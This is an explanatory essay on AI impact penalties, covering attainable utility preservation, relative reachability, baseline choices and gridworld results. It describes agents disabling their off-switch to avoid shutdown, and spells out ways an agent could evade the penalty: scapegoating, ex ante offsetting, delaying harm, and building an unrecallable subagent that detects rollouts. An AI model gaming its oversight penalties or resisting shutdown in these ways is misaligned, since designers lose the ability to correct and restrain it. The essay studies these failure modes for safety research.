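The person in the Sushi world would have eaten the dish anyway, so the inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to stop the meal. This baseline works less well when people react to the agent. Suppose a robot clearing a table moves some sushi to the kitchen counter, where a hungry visitor sees it and eats it. If the robot had done nothing, the visitor would have walked past and the sushi would have survived, so the robot is penalized as if it had thrown the sushi away. The robot can lower its penalty by keeping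 the visitor out of the kitchen.

In 2018, researchers generalized this into a dilemma between clinginess and scapegoating. A clingy agent avoids certain effects and also stops other people from causing them. A scapegoating agent gets other people to cause the effects for it. If the agent is penalized for effects that other people cause, it has a reason to be clingy, and if it isn't, it has a reason to scapegoat.

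One attempt to avoid the first problem holds people's behaviour fixed. The agent predicts how people will respond to its plan, then works out what would happen if they behaved the same way while it did nothing. Whatever people do in both cases cancels out. This works if the agent's actions don't change what people are able to do. It fails if the agent pushes a vase to the left and someone then breaks it. In the comparison, the person swings at the same spot but the vase isn't there, so it survives and the agent is blamed for the breakage.

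A finer version goes through the plan one step at a time and penalizes the agent only for what each action adds. By the time the person breaks the vase, both sides of the comparison include the push, so the breakage no longer counts against the agent. But the agent can also escape the penalty by threatening someone until they break the vase. To distinguish the threat from the innocent push, the designer has to decide which kinds of influence over people are acceptable. Designers turned to side-effect penalties largely to avoid writing down such judgements.

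The clingy side of the dilemma is weaker than it first appears. Under the inaction baseline, people in the comparison world go about their lives, so locking them up would be a large deviation. The agent gains only by suppressing reactions to its own behaviour, and often the easiest way to do that is to avoid provoking them, which is what we would want. The problem is serious when the task is meant to change what people do. An agent that has found a cancer cure could keep its penalty low by keeping the cure secret. It is also unclear what people would do in the comparison world. If an expensive AI did nothing, its owners would probably conclude that the design had failed and build another, so the baseline would include the effects of a different AI.

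Blame can also be divided. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides an outcome among the parties by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. The sushi disappears only if the robot moves it and the visitor eats it, so each gets half the blame. Breaking the vase under threat also takes two parties, one to threaten and one to give in, so each again gets half. Sharing the blame weakens both incentives, but it doesn't distinguish coercion from coincidence.

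The scapegoating argument is harder to answer, though it rests on reasoning alone. It assumes an agent that predicts everyone perfectly and can tell which parts of the world are agents. The experiments don't test it, because the hungry person in the Sushi gridworld eats whatever arrives and never reacts to anything.

The dilemma is much smaller for programs and machines that the agent builds. An agent can tightly control its own file-deleting program without restricting anyone's freedom, so it can be held responsible for everything the program does. But the penalty then has to treat people and subagents differently, and Armstrong had already argued that subagents are almost impossible to define. An exemption meant to protect other agents' choices would also cover the program, unless the designer finds a way to exclude it.

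## 2018 to 2019: judging each action separately and predicting its later effects

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline and a new deviation measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018). In 2019, he and colleagues published a simpler version and a set of experiments.

### Attainable utility preservation

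AUP is based on the idea that pursuing one goal changes how well an agent can pursue others. If a factory robot spills paint, every goal that needs a clean floor becomes harder to achieve, and if it breaks a machine, so does every goal that needs the machine's products. The designers don't know exactly which reward they should have written, but an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals has probably kept its ability to pursue the right one, so the designers can still correct the reward later.

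The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent is not asked to pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values compared with a no-op:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

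total reward = task reward − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of all the Q_i(s, no-op). The penalty is divided by it because the auxiliary rewards could be in any units. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 20 and 20 to an agent that does nothing for one step. Breaking a vase lowers the second value from 20 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. The penalty is 15 and the scale is 50, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 15/50, or about 0.2 points.

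Scaling also gives λ a natural upper limit. In the experiments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can't collect any more auxiliary reward. The auxiliary values all drop to zero, which makes the penalty equal to the scale, and the agent loses λ. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, the agent is left with 1 − λ, so it never finishes the task when λ is above 1.

Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, giving every state in the gridworld a reward between 0 and 1. None of these goals had anything to do with crates or vases. Five were still enough to discourage side effects, although the standard setting was 30. This is probably because trapping a crate in a corner or leaving the agent unable to move changes how well the agent can achieve almost any goal. If values for different goals were unrelated, the designer would need an enormous number of random goals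 before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects".

Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP in which each state is an auxiliary goal with a reward of 1 for reaching it. AUP takes less computation. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability requires computing reachability for a million pairs of states, while AUP needs one table of values for each auxiliary goal.

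### Charging each change once

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the next comparison starts from the state after the rescue, with the vase safe on the floor, so the agent incurs no penalty for standing still. Putting the vase back on the belt would be a new change that incurs a new penalty and earns no reward.

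The agent is therefore penalized for the rescue once, at the same step as it earns the reward. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a short proof that an agent can't reduce such a penalty by offsetting, because each step adds zero or more to the total. When Krakovna and colleagues tried the stepwise baseline in 2019, every penalty that used it passed both conveyor-belt tests, Sushi and Vase. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that this had seemed to settle the matter in favour of the stepwise baseline, though she later changed her mind.

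The new baseline also helps when people react to what the agent has done. If a robot puts sushi on the kitchen counter and a visitor eats it ten minutes later, the sushi is by then already on the counter in both of the worlds being compared, so the robot has no reason to stop the visitor.

One kind of offsetting remains possible, which Turner's 2018 post calls *ex ante* (before the event). An agent that expects to be penalized for people's reaction to its plan can first take an action that carries a small penalty and will soften the reaction. For example, it might lock the kitchen door before moving the sushi. Each action still adds to the total penalty, but the total is lower than it would have been with the door open.

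### What a one-step comparison misses

The property that removes the incentive to offset also leaves delayed harm unpenalized. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and then does nothing, and the vase falls off the end two steps later.

| Time | Actual world | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the action | Vase whole, on the belt | Vase whole, on the floor |
| One step later | Vase whole, on the belt | Vase whole, on the belt |
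| Two steps later | Vase broken | Vase broken |

The two worlds differ only in the first row, when the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues later gave the starker example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The inaction baseline would have counted the breakage as an effect of the agent in both cases.

AUP also has this problem, even though its Q-values include future rewards. They are calculated as if, from the next step onwards, the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can. An agent whose goal was to keep the vase whole would take it back off the belt, so putting it there hardly lowers the Q-value for that goal. But the real agent is pursuing its own task and won't go back for the vase.

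Turner and colleagues worked this out for an agent that shuts down after two steps unless it first disables its off-switch. Its single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step that it is on. Disabling the switch at once keeps the agent on forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points with γ = 0.996. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, which they value at γ/(1 − γ), or 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is the difference, 1 point. If the penalty were instead measured against what would really happen if the agent kept doing nothing, which is shutdown, it would be about 250.

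Even a penalty of 1 looks too high. The agent is still on during the step when it waits, so by the paper's definitions the two values should be equal and the penalty zero. But a penalty of 1 would still be small. After scaling, with λ = 0.67, it would subtract less than 0.003 points, while reaching the goal earns the agent 1 point.

### Inaction rollouts

Both research teams dealt with this by adding inaction rollouts, which predict what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. Before acting, the agent makes two predictions. In the first, it takes the action and then does nothing. In the second, it does nothing from the start. If the action would put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first prediction and stays whole in the second. The agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it acts, before the vase breaks.

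Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later time step, which was step 9 in their experiments. In the off-switch example, the agent is on at step 9 in one prediction and off in the other, so the penalty is large, as it should be.

A comparison at a single moment is simple to compute, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it ignores everything that happens afterwards. It can also miss effects that begin and end before that moment. *Towards a New Impact Measure* addresses temporary effects by measuring the agent's abilities both right after the action and after a long wait, and using the larger penalty.

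Comparisons of this kind miss any harm that occurs after their last step. The 2018 proposal suggested dividing time into long periods, such as 100 years, and applying the penalty only to the current one. Turner listed "impact shunting" as one way to cheat, in which an agent uses some mechanism to delay an effect until the period ends. An agent might also put off its most consequential actions until late in the period, when the penalty would cover less of what follows.

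As a defence, Turner suggested penalizing every action that doesn't make the main goal more achievable than doing nothing would. If the goal is to make paperclips, building a delay mechanism doesn't help, so the agent would be penalized for building it. This works only if behaviour is divided into small enough actions. If "go to the shop and buy food" counts as one action, an agent can include a detour and still avoid the penalty.

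### Adding up the whole future

Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by comparing the predictions at every future step and giving later steps less weight. Let V(s) be the value of state s for some goal, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular state from there. Let s_0 be s itself and s_k the state after k no-ops. The rollout value of s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · V(s_k)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is a weighted average of the values along the rollout. The penalty then compares RV for the actual state with RV for the baseline state.

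A computer can't add up infinitely many terms one by one, but it can use a recursion, a rule that gets the value of one state from the value of the next. To find it, separate the first term of the sum from the rest:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + (1 − γ) · [γ · V(s_1) + γ² · V(s_2) + …]

Every term in the brackets contains a factor γ. Taking it out leaves γ times the rollout value of s_1, the next state under a no-op:

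RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(s_1)

The paper prints a slightly different rule, RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s) + γ · RV(s_1)), which doesn't match its own sum. In a world where nothing ever changes and V is always 1, the average should be 1. The derived rule gives 1, but at γ = 0.9 the printed one gives about 0.11, because it multiplies by (1 − γ) again at every step. This is probably a misprint, but using it in a program would shrink the weight of an effect two steps away by a factor of 100 at the same γ.

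Both rules assume that a no-op can lead to only one next state. Krakovna and colleagues made the same assumption in their implementation. It didn't hold in the off-switch gridworld, so they have no results for the stepwise baseline there.

In the belt example, the weighting makes the penalty smaller the later the harm occurs. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, the rollout value is 1. If it puts the vase on the belt and the vase breaks after n steps, only the first n terms are nonzero, and they add up to 1 − γ^n. The difference, before multiplying by λ, is γ^n.

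| Vase breaks after | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 steps | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 500 steps | almost 0 | 0.007 | 0.13 |

The vase is equally broken in every row, but at γ = 0.9 the penalty for using a long belt is less than a hundredth of the penalty for using a short one. Because the penalty shrinks as the harm is delayed, an agent that can choose between a quick process and a slow one has a reason to choose the slow one. A single comparison at step 9 has a more abrupt cutoff. It counts all of the damage if the vase breaks after 2 steps and none of it if the vase breaks after 50.

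The designer could use a γ closer to 1 in the rollout than in the task reward, since the method doesn't require the two to be equal. The agent would then depend on predictions much further ahead, where its model of the world is likely to be less accurate.

When the agent writes the program that deletes a folder of files next week, the deletion is so many steps away that the penalty is practically zero at any γ in the table. The agent receives no penalty when the files disappear either, because by then the program is running in the baseline too. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty can count the harm only through the prediction made when the agent acts.

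In principle, a long enough rollout includes the effects of programs and other subagents, because they keep working while the agent does nothing. Turner expected in 2018 that creating a powerful successor would incur about the same penalty as becoming one, since the AUP penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect.

Rollouts can also make an agent behave oddly because they assume that it does nothing after its next action, an assumption that Lindner and colleagues later criticized. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, the agent had to cross a dog's path without running the dog over. The agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross, because if it had stepped out earlier, it would have been standing in the dog's way in the rollout.

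### Seven agents in five worlds

Turner and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by changing one at a time. They used five gridworlds, each with one undesirable behaviour:

- Options: the agent pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- Damage: the agent bumps into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: the agent disables its off-switch, which would otherwise shut it down after two steps.
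- Offset: the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back.
- Interference: the agent stops a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, or in Offset for rescuing the vase. The researchers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, that deducted 2 points for the undesirable behaviour. In Correction, the agent couldn't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome was for it to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

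In the results below, "Standard" is an ordinary learning agent with no penalty. "Model-free AUP" learns from experience and compares each action with a single no-op, without rollouts. The other five agents have a perfect model of their world and plan nine steps ahead. Three are versions of AUP with one change each: a starting-state baseline, an inaction baseline, or a penalty on losses only. The relative reachability agent uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses.

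| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
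| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Full AUP passed every test. Model-free AUP failed only Correction, where its one-step comparison gives the tiny penalty calculated above. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it wouldn't have finished any task. The other agents' failures in Offset and Interference match faults in the inaction and starting-state baselines that had already appeared in the 2018 experiments.

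The experiment is good evidence that the choice of baseline and the choice between penalizing only losses and penalizing all changes matter separately, but it is much weaker evidence about delayed effects. Correction is the only one of the five worlds where the model-free agent failed for lack of a rollout, and the delay there is two steps. The length of the rollout hardly affected the results, as long as it included the relevant event. With perfect models and episodes of 20 steps, slow harm could not occur. The agent could only move and push, so it could not build anything that would act on its behalf.

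The table also doesn't show that AUP is a better deviation measure than relative reachability, because the two agents used different baselines and differed in whether they penalized gains. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized all changes. Turner reprinted the study in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, but dropped the relative reachability row from the table and stated as fact that the modified version would pass. That is plausible, but Turner still inferred it from how the other variants behaved.

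Krakovna and colleagues separately compared the same design choices. A DeepMind post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, compares the two studies and finds that they largely agree, except on the off-switch test with a starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

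### All changes, or only losses

Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach. AUP also penalizes gains in the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, even though nobody minds if it gets better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, and all its auxiliary values will fall to zero. Hiding would keep those values high, which is a gain for every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply.

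In the off-switch example, suppose a rollout predicts a value of 250 if the agent disables the switch and 0 if it does nothing. The two rules give very different results:

losses only: max(0 − 250, 0) = 0

all changes: |0 − 250| = 250

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Their relative reachability and attainable utility agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. This result depends on how a gridworld represents shutdown. It didn't hold in an older gridworld where interruption leaves the agent stuck on its square instead of ending the episode.

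*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* warns that penalizing gains in reachability as well as losses can hold an agent back from making desirable changes. Building a bridge, for example, makes many places easier to reach, and the agent would be penalized for it just as it would for tearing a bridge down. Penalizing gains also brings back offsetting when combined with the inaction baseline. In the Vase world, undiscounted relative reachability had avoided offsetting because an intact vase only adds options. Once the agent was penalized for those extra options, it put the vase back on the belt.

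More generally, a rule that counts all changes treats preventing an event the same as causing it. This is intended when the event is the agent's own shutdown through an off-switch. But the agent's auxiliary values don't show whether it has prevented its shutdown or removed an ordinary obstacle that would have stopped its work.

### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline works well only if doing nothing is safe at every step. Krakovna and colleagues use the driving agent that can spill coffee without penalty to illustrate the problem. On a winding road, the car would crash if the agent stopped steering at any point, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. The plain inaction baseline has the same fault only if the car is already moving when the agent starts, because a parked car would stay parked if the agent did nothing.

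With the stepwise baseline, a penalty that counts only losses does not penalize the agent for spilling the coffee. Counting all changes makes the agent's incentives worse, because it penalizes careful driving slightly more than driving and spilling the coffee. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 250 if the agent steers and keeps the car clean, 249 if it steers and spills the coffee, and 10 if it does nothing and the car crashes. The penalty is then |250 − 10| = 240 for careful driving and |249 − 10| = 239 for driving and spilling the coffee.

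Steering now incurs a large penalty. With AUP's usual scaling, the agent divides 240 by the value of doing nothing, which is 10, and gets 24. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for one turn of the wheel is about 16 points. If arriving is worth 1 point, the agent does best by letting the car crash. The arithmetic is the same as for the off-switch because in both cases acting preserves the agent's abilities and doing nothing destroys them. A penalty heavy enough to make the agent accept shutdown can also make it accept a crash. Scaling by the penalty for some mild action, which Turner and colleagues also allow, avoids dividing by a small number, but the penalty for steering is still larger the worse the crash would be.

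Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a safer default policy, such as following the road. The agent is then penalized for spilling coffee, because the seats would stay clean under that policy, but not for ordinary steering. They note that such a policy is hard to define without reference to a particular task. A surgical robot halfway through an operation needs a different default from a car, and someone has to write each one. The penalty also leaves out harm that the default itself would cause. If the default follows the road without braking for pedestrians, the agent is not penalized for hitting one.

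The baseline was meant to show what happens by default, good or bad, so using a safe default would also change its purpose. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer already has a baseline policy and leave the choice of that policy to future work.

A designer could instead treat the whole drive as one action and compare it with leaving the car in the garage. The penalty would then count both the coffee and a crash. But during the drive, this comparison is the same as the plain inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for everything other drivers do in response to it. It also receives a single penalty for the whole trip, which gives it little information about which turn of the wheel caused the damage.

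## Early 2020: how an agent could build a subagent and escape the penalty

In February 2020, Stuart Armstrong considered agents that can build things, a case the earlier experiments had left out. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the fullest version of his argument that an agent under AUP can build a second robot without being penalized, then have that robot do the task largely free of the penalty. This works because the AUP penalty depends on what the agent itself could achieve, and the formula doesn't include the second robot's abilities.

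Armstrong trained no agents. The argument concerns what a perfect planner would do, and a learning agent might never discover the trick.

### A gridworld with spare parts

An agent stands in a small gridworld with three robot parts to its west. Each turn it can move one square, do nothing, speak, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. It can therefore assemble the parts into a subagent, a second robot with the same abilities. A blue button in the east gives 1 point of task reward the first time any robot steps on it, so the agent gains as much by sending the subagent as by going itself.

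The only auxiliary goal gives 1 point the first time any robot steps on a red button. Pressing the button is not part of the agent's task. If the agent is d steps away and walks straight there, the goal is worth γ^d. The agent starts 8 steps away, so with γ = 0.95 the goal is initially worth 0.95^8, or about 0.66. The penalty depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes this value.

An earlier post in the series, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020), explains better what a goal like the red button is for, since the button looks harmless on its own. In the post's world, the agent has to walk down a very long corridor to reach the blue button. Alcoves along one side contain glowing squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere afterwards, which represents becoming very powerful. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, and being there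 is worth a large reward Ω. An agent k steps from the nearest glowing square therefore values the goal at Ω · γ^(k+1).

Suppose Ω is 1,000 and the agent is two steps from a glowing square. Moving one step closer raises the value from 857 to about 902, so the penalty for that step is 45 points before multiplying by λ, while pressing the blue button earns 1 point. The agent can avoid this penalty by zigzagging down the corridor, always staying two steps from the nearest glowing square. It reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, so AUP works as its designer intended. Armstrong then puts robot parts within the agent's reach.

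### Under the stepwise baseline, only the building counts

The stepwise inaction baseline never penalizes a no-op, so once the subagent is running, the agent can do nothing forever without penalty, whatever the subagent does. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong points out that this holds for every deviation measure, because the agent's action and the baseline are both no-ops. Measures that compare two particular states can still penalize a no-op if chance events make those states differ. AUP compares expected values, so its penalty for a no-op is exactly zero even when chance events occur.

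A commenter on that post objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, and that subagents aren't needed to show this. The vase on the conveyor belt, for example, shows it without one. But in that case the agent only avoids a penalty for some damage. A subagent can carry out the whole task while the agent that built it stands still, using methods that the penalty would have deterred the agent from using itself.

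So a stepwise penalty can restrain the subagent only by penalizing the agent for building it. In the gridworld, building it incurs no penalty. While the agent is assembling the subagent in the square to its south, its best way of pursuing the auxiliary goal is still to walk to the red button. A turn spent on assembly leaves the agent exactly as far from the button as a turn spent doing nothing, so the auxiliary value is the same in both cases.

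The agent assembles the robot without legs, writes its program, and only then attaches the legs and switches it on. The program has two lines:

1. Do nothing for your first two turns.
2. After that, do whatever the agent wants done.

The subagent idles for two turns because the red button might be close to it. If the subagent could move at once, it might reach the button before the agent could, or get in the agent's way, and switching it on would then change the value of the auxiliary goal. With a two-turn head start, the agent does at least as well by walking to the button itself, so switching on the subagent incurs no penalty. By the time the subagent starts to move, the agent is standing still and the penalty no longer applies.

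Armstrong also gives a general version, in which the subagent makes a conditional promise. Assume that the agent can build the subagent in one action, and that the subagent can see which policy the agent is following. If the agent starts to pursue auxiliary goal i, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise it gets on with the task. Q_i(s, build) is the value of goal i if the agent builds the subagent and then pursues only that goal. In that case the subagent would disappear, so

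Q_i(s, build) = Q_i(s, no-op)

and the penalty for building is zero for every auxiliary goal. In reality the agent never pursues any of these goals, so the subagent never has to keep its promise.

The subagent doesn't have to take itself apart. If building it used up a turn or some materials, it can promise the agent just enough help to make up for the loss. If it would be too useful, it can promise to get in the agent's way.

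The argument is a proof given its assumptions, but it doesn't show that an agent could avoid changing some auxiliary value while building a subagent step by step. Armstrong called this the part of the argument most open to criticism.

Another commenter said the reasoning was circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on whether the agent is doing what is best for the auxiliary goal, but what is best for that goal depends on how the subagent behaves. Armstrong replied that the agent could program the subagent to get out of the way as soon as the agent starts moving. Walking to the red button, rather than standing still, is then clearly the best way to pursue the goal. This works well with one button, but with dozens of goals the subagent would have trouble inferring the agent's aim from its first few movements. For that case, Armstrong suggested that the agent could let the subagent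 read its mind.

### Rollouts describe a future that may never happen

Inaction rollouts should catch this, since they predict what happens after the agent acts. Armstrong considers a more general kind of rollout, which assumes that the agent will follow some fixed policy π₀ for a number of turns. The penalty then compares the auxiliary values at the end of the two predictions. The subagent can evade this with a different program:

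1. As long as the agent follows π₀, preserve its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Apart from that, do as you please.
2. If the agent ever departs from π₀, do as you please immediately.

Suppose the agent drives back to a charging point under π₀. When the agent considers building the subagent, both predictions show the agent driving back. In the prediction where the subagent exists, it sees this and protects the auxiliary values, so the predictions match and the penalty is zero. But once the agent has built the subagent, it stands still. The subagent notices that the agent hasn't set off, infers that it isn't in the predicted future, and drops all restrictions. The agent incurs no further penalty, because each of its later actions is a no-op compared with a no-op.

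This trick fails if π₀ does nothing. The agent then does nothing in both the prediction and reality, so the subagent can't tell them apart. Anything the subagent would do in reality also appears in the prediction, where it counts against the agent when the agent builds the subagent. The trick also fails if the rollout uses the policy the agent will actually follow.

This exception matters because Turner's and Krakovna's teams had used no-op rollouts, so the evasion with π₀ works against a design that neither team had tested. The evasion is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to replace the no-op with a safer default, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for cars. In the comments, Armstrong advises using the same policy as the alternative to the agent's last action and as the policy in the rollout.

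Armstrong first thought that an agent could evade even a no-op rollout with a signal. After building the subagent, the agent would make a trivial movement, such as spinning on the spot, to show the subagent that this was reality and not a rollout. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the penalty for spinning compares a future in which the agent spins and then waits with one in which it only waits. The subagent acts freely in the first and behaves well in the second, so spinning incurs the penalty that the agent avoided when it built the subagent. Armstrong corrected the post.

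With no-op rollouts, then, the agent is penalized when it builds the subagent, and not afterwards. That penalty covers what the subagent later does within the rollout. Armstrong observes that this amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. The agent may want this change of baseline for its own sake. A commenter pointed out that on a winding road, an agent could stop the repeated penalties for steering by building a subagent to steer.

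### A short corridor and a long one

Nothing in Armstrong's gridworld moves unless a robot moves it, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state, in which the auxiliary goal is worth γ^8. Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains in the agent's ability. Before multiplying by λ, it is

penalty = max(γ^d − γ^8, 0)

The penalty is zero as long as the agent stays at least 8 steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one. On the square beside the red button, d is 1 and the penalty for that turn alone is 0.95 − 0.66 = 0.29, with smaller penalties on the squares on either side. If λ is large, an agent without a subagent takes a winding corridor far from the red button and reaches the blue one in 28 turns. A subagent can go straight to the blue button in 9 turns.

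| Plan | Turns until the blue button | Task reward at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.24 |
| Subagent takes the short corridor, no building time | 9 | 0.63 |
| The same, with 5 turns to build it | 14 | 0.49 |
| The same, with 19 turns to build it | 28 | 0.24 |

Building the subagent therefore pays if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The subagent can walk past the red button because the penalty depends on the agent, which is still at the start. To calculate the penalty, we suppose that the agent switches to pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as it can, while the subagent follows its program and continues to the blue button. The agent would have to walk 8 steps, so the value is still 0.66 and the penalty is zero. The value calculated for the subagent would be 0.95.

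In this map, a one-way door stands just before the blue button. A robot that has gone through it can't get back to the red button, so the agent incurs no penalty for ending its route close to the red button. Without the door, the last squares of the winding corridor are also less than 8 steps from the red button, so every route to the blue button incurs a penalty. The agent can still stay at home and send a subagent without a penalty. A designer who raises λ to make the agent more cautious then only gives it a stronger reason to build one.

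### The boulder, and the price of letting go

A natural repair would be to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, since the agent could have programmed a subagent next to the red button to turn south and press it. But the designer would first need a definition of a subagent, which Armstrong had been unable to find.

Even with a good definition, the designer would still have to decide what the subagent "could" do. Armstrong imagines a subagent with no brain that goes straight ahead, and then replaces it with a boulder. If the agent sets a boulder rolling past the red button, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, because its momentum determines its path. But the subagent's program determines its path too, and both paths follow from the laws of physics. Nobody had a principle explaining why the subagent has choices and the boulder does not,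 which a penalty on the subagent's abilities would need.

To escape the penalty, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. Suppose the agent could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey. When the subagent is next to the red button, the agent's best way of pursuing the auxiliary goal is to shout, so the value of the goal jumps to 0.95. An obedient subagent is in effect part of the agent, so it would also have to take the long corridor to avoid the penalty.

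To avoid a penalty for gaining abilities, the agent therefore has to build a subagent it can't command. It should write the subagent's program early and make it hard to change. If the agent could still reprogram a nearly finished subagent, it could redirect the subagent to the auxiliary goal, which might count as a gain in ability. This is bad for the designer, because the penalty gives the agent a reason to release machines it can't recall.

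### From "do not gain the power" to "do not do it"

The penalty still constrains the subagent somewhat under the inaction baseline. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so any robot going that way has to step on it. Once the agent has built a subagent that will take this route, the agent can best pursue the auxiliary goal by waiting. The goal's value rises to 1 as the subagent approaches the button, and the agent's penalty rises with it. If λ is large, the subagent has to take the longer route.

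Armstrong changes the auxiliary goal to show how little of the restriction is left. The new goal gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can step onto the button, stay for two turns and walk on without a penalty, because two turns give no auxiliary reward. The agent itself can't avoid the penalty this way. Its penalty is calculated as if it were about to pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which would include leaving the button after an odd number of turns. Every step it takes towards the button therefore still counts as a gain in ability.

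The penalty was meant to discourage the agent from becoming more able to get this reward, but it only discourages the subagent from getting the reward.

Armstrong compares this weaker rule with "twenty billion questions", Armstrong and Levinstein's name for comparing a huge number of variables between a world with the AI on and a world with it off. *The mathematics of reduced impact* described an early form, "twenty (million) questions", with suggested variables ranging from the GDP of every country to ticket prices for travelling circuses. The penalty counts changes in the variables whoever causes them, and doesn't depend on what any particular agent could do. Armstrong calls this kind of measure non-indexical, while AUP and relative reachability are indexical because they refer to one particular agent. Under twenty billion questions with the inaction baseline, an agent may still build a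 subagent, but doing so gives it no more freedom.

AUP with a subagent resembles twenty billion questions in form, but it usually involves far fewer questions. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted so many variables because the number of distinguishable worlds grows exponentially with them. Just 300 yes-or-no variables give 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, more than the number of particles in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein also excluded variables tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, though they would accept the electricity use of a whole county.

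A subagent has a lot of freedom if it only has to avoid raising the 30 random rewards of the 2019 AUP experiments. In the teleport world, as Armstrong notes in the discussion of the *Stepwise inaction* post, the subagent still can't press the red button, but it can acquire the power to teleport, which the button was meant to prevent.

Adding more auxiliary goals might help. Armstrong expected that a set of goals rich enough to work like twenty billion questions would probably stop the agent from doing anything. A commenter on the *Appendix* post disagreed that a rich set must work that way, and proposed using every goal that is a weighted sum of the pixel values in the agent's camera image. Neither tested this.

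### Penalties on losing power

The subagent is much less useful under relative reachability, which penalizes only losses of ability. Armstrong moves the red button to a side branch of the long corridor, 15 steps from the agent, so the auxiliary goal is worth 0.95^15, or 0.46, at the start. The penalty applies whenever the value the agent could attain falls below this. The agent can avoid it by taking the long route to the blue button and staying within 15 steps of the red one.

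The agent can also stay where it is and send a subagent by the short route. This incurs no penalty, but it doesn't get around the penalty, because the agent can still reach the red button. To test whether a subagent can help the agent avoid the penalty when it really does lose an ability, Armstrong removes the subagent's legs. The agent now has to give up its own legs to make the subagent move, and then it can't walk.

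If the subagent leaves and never presses the red button, the agent can no longer get the button pressed. The value of the auxiliary goal falls from 0.46 to 0, and the agent incurs a penalty for the difference every turn. The penalty is the same even if the subagent stays close to the button.

The subagent could instead go straight to the red button and press it within 15 turns. The agent incurs no penalty while the subagent is travelling, because the agent only has to wait for the auxiliary reward. But the button works only once, so after the subagent presses it, the goal is worth nothing and the agent is penalized from then on. An agent that has crippled itself therefore can't rely on an independent subagent to avoid the penalty.

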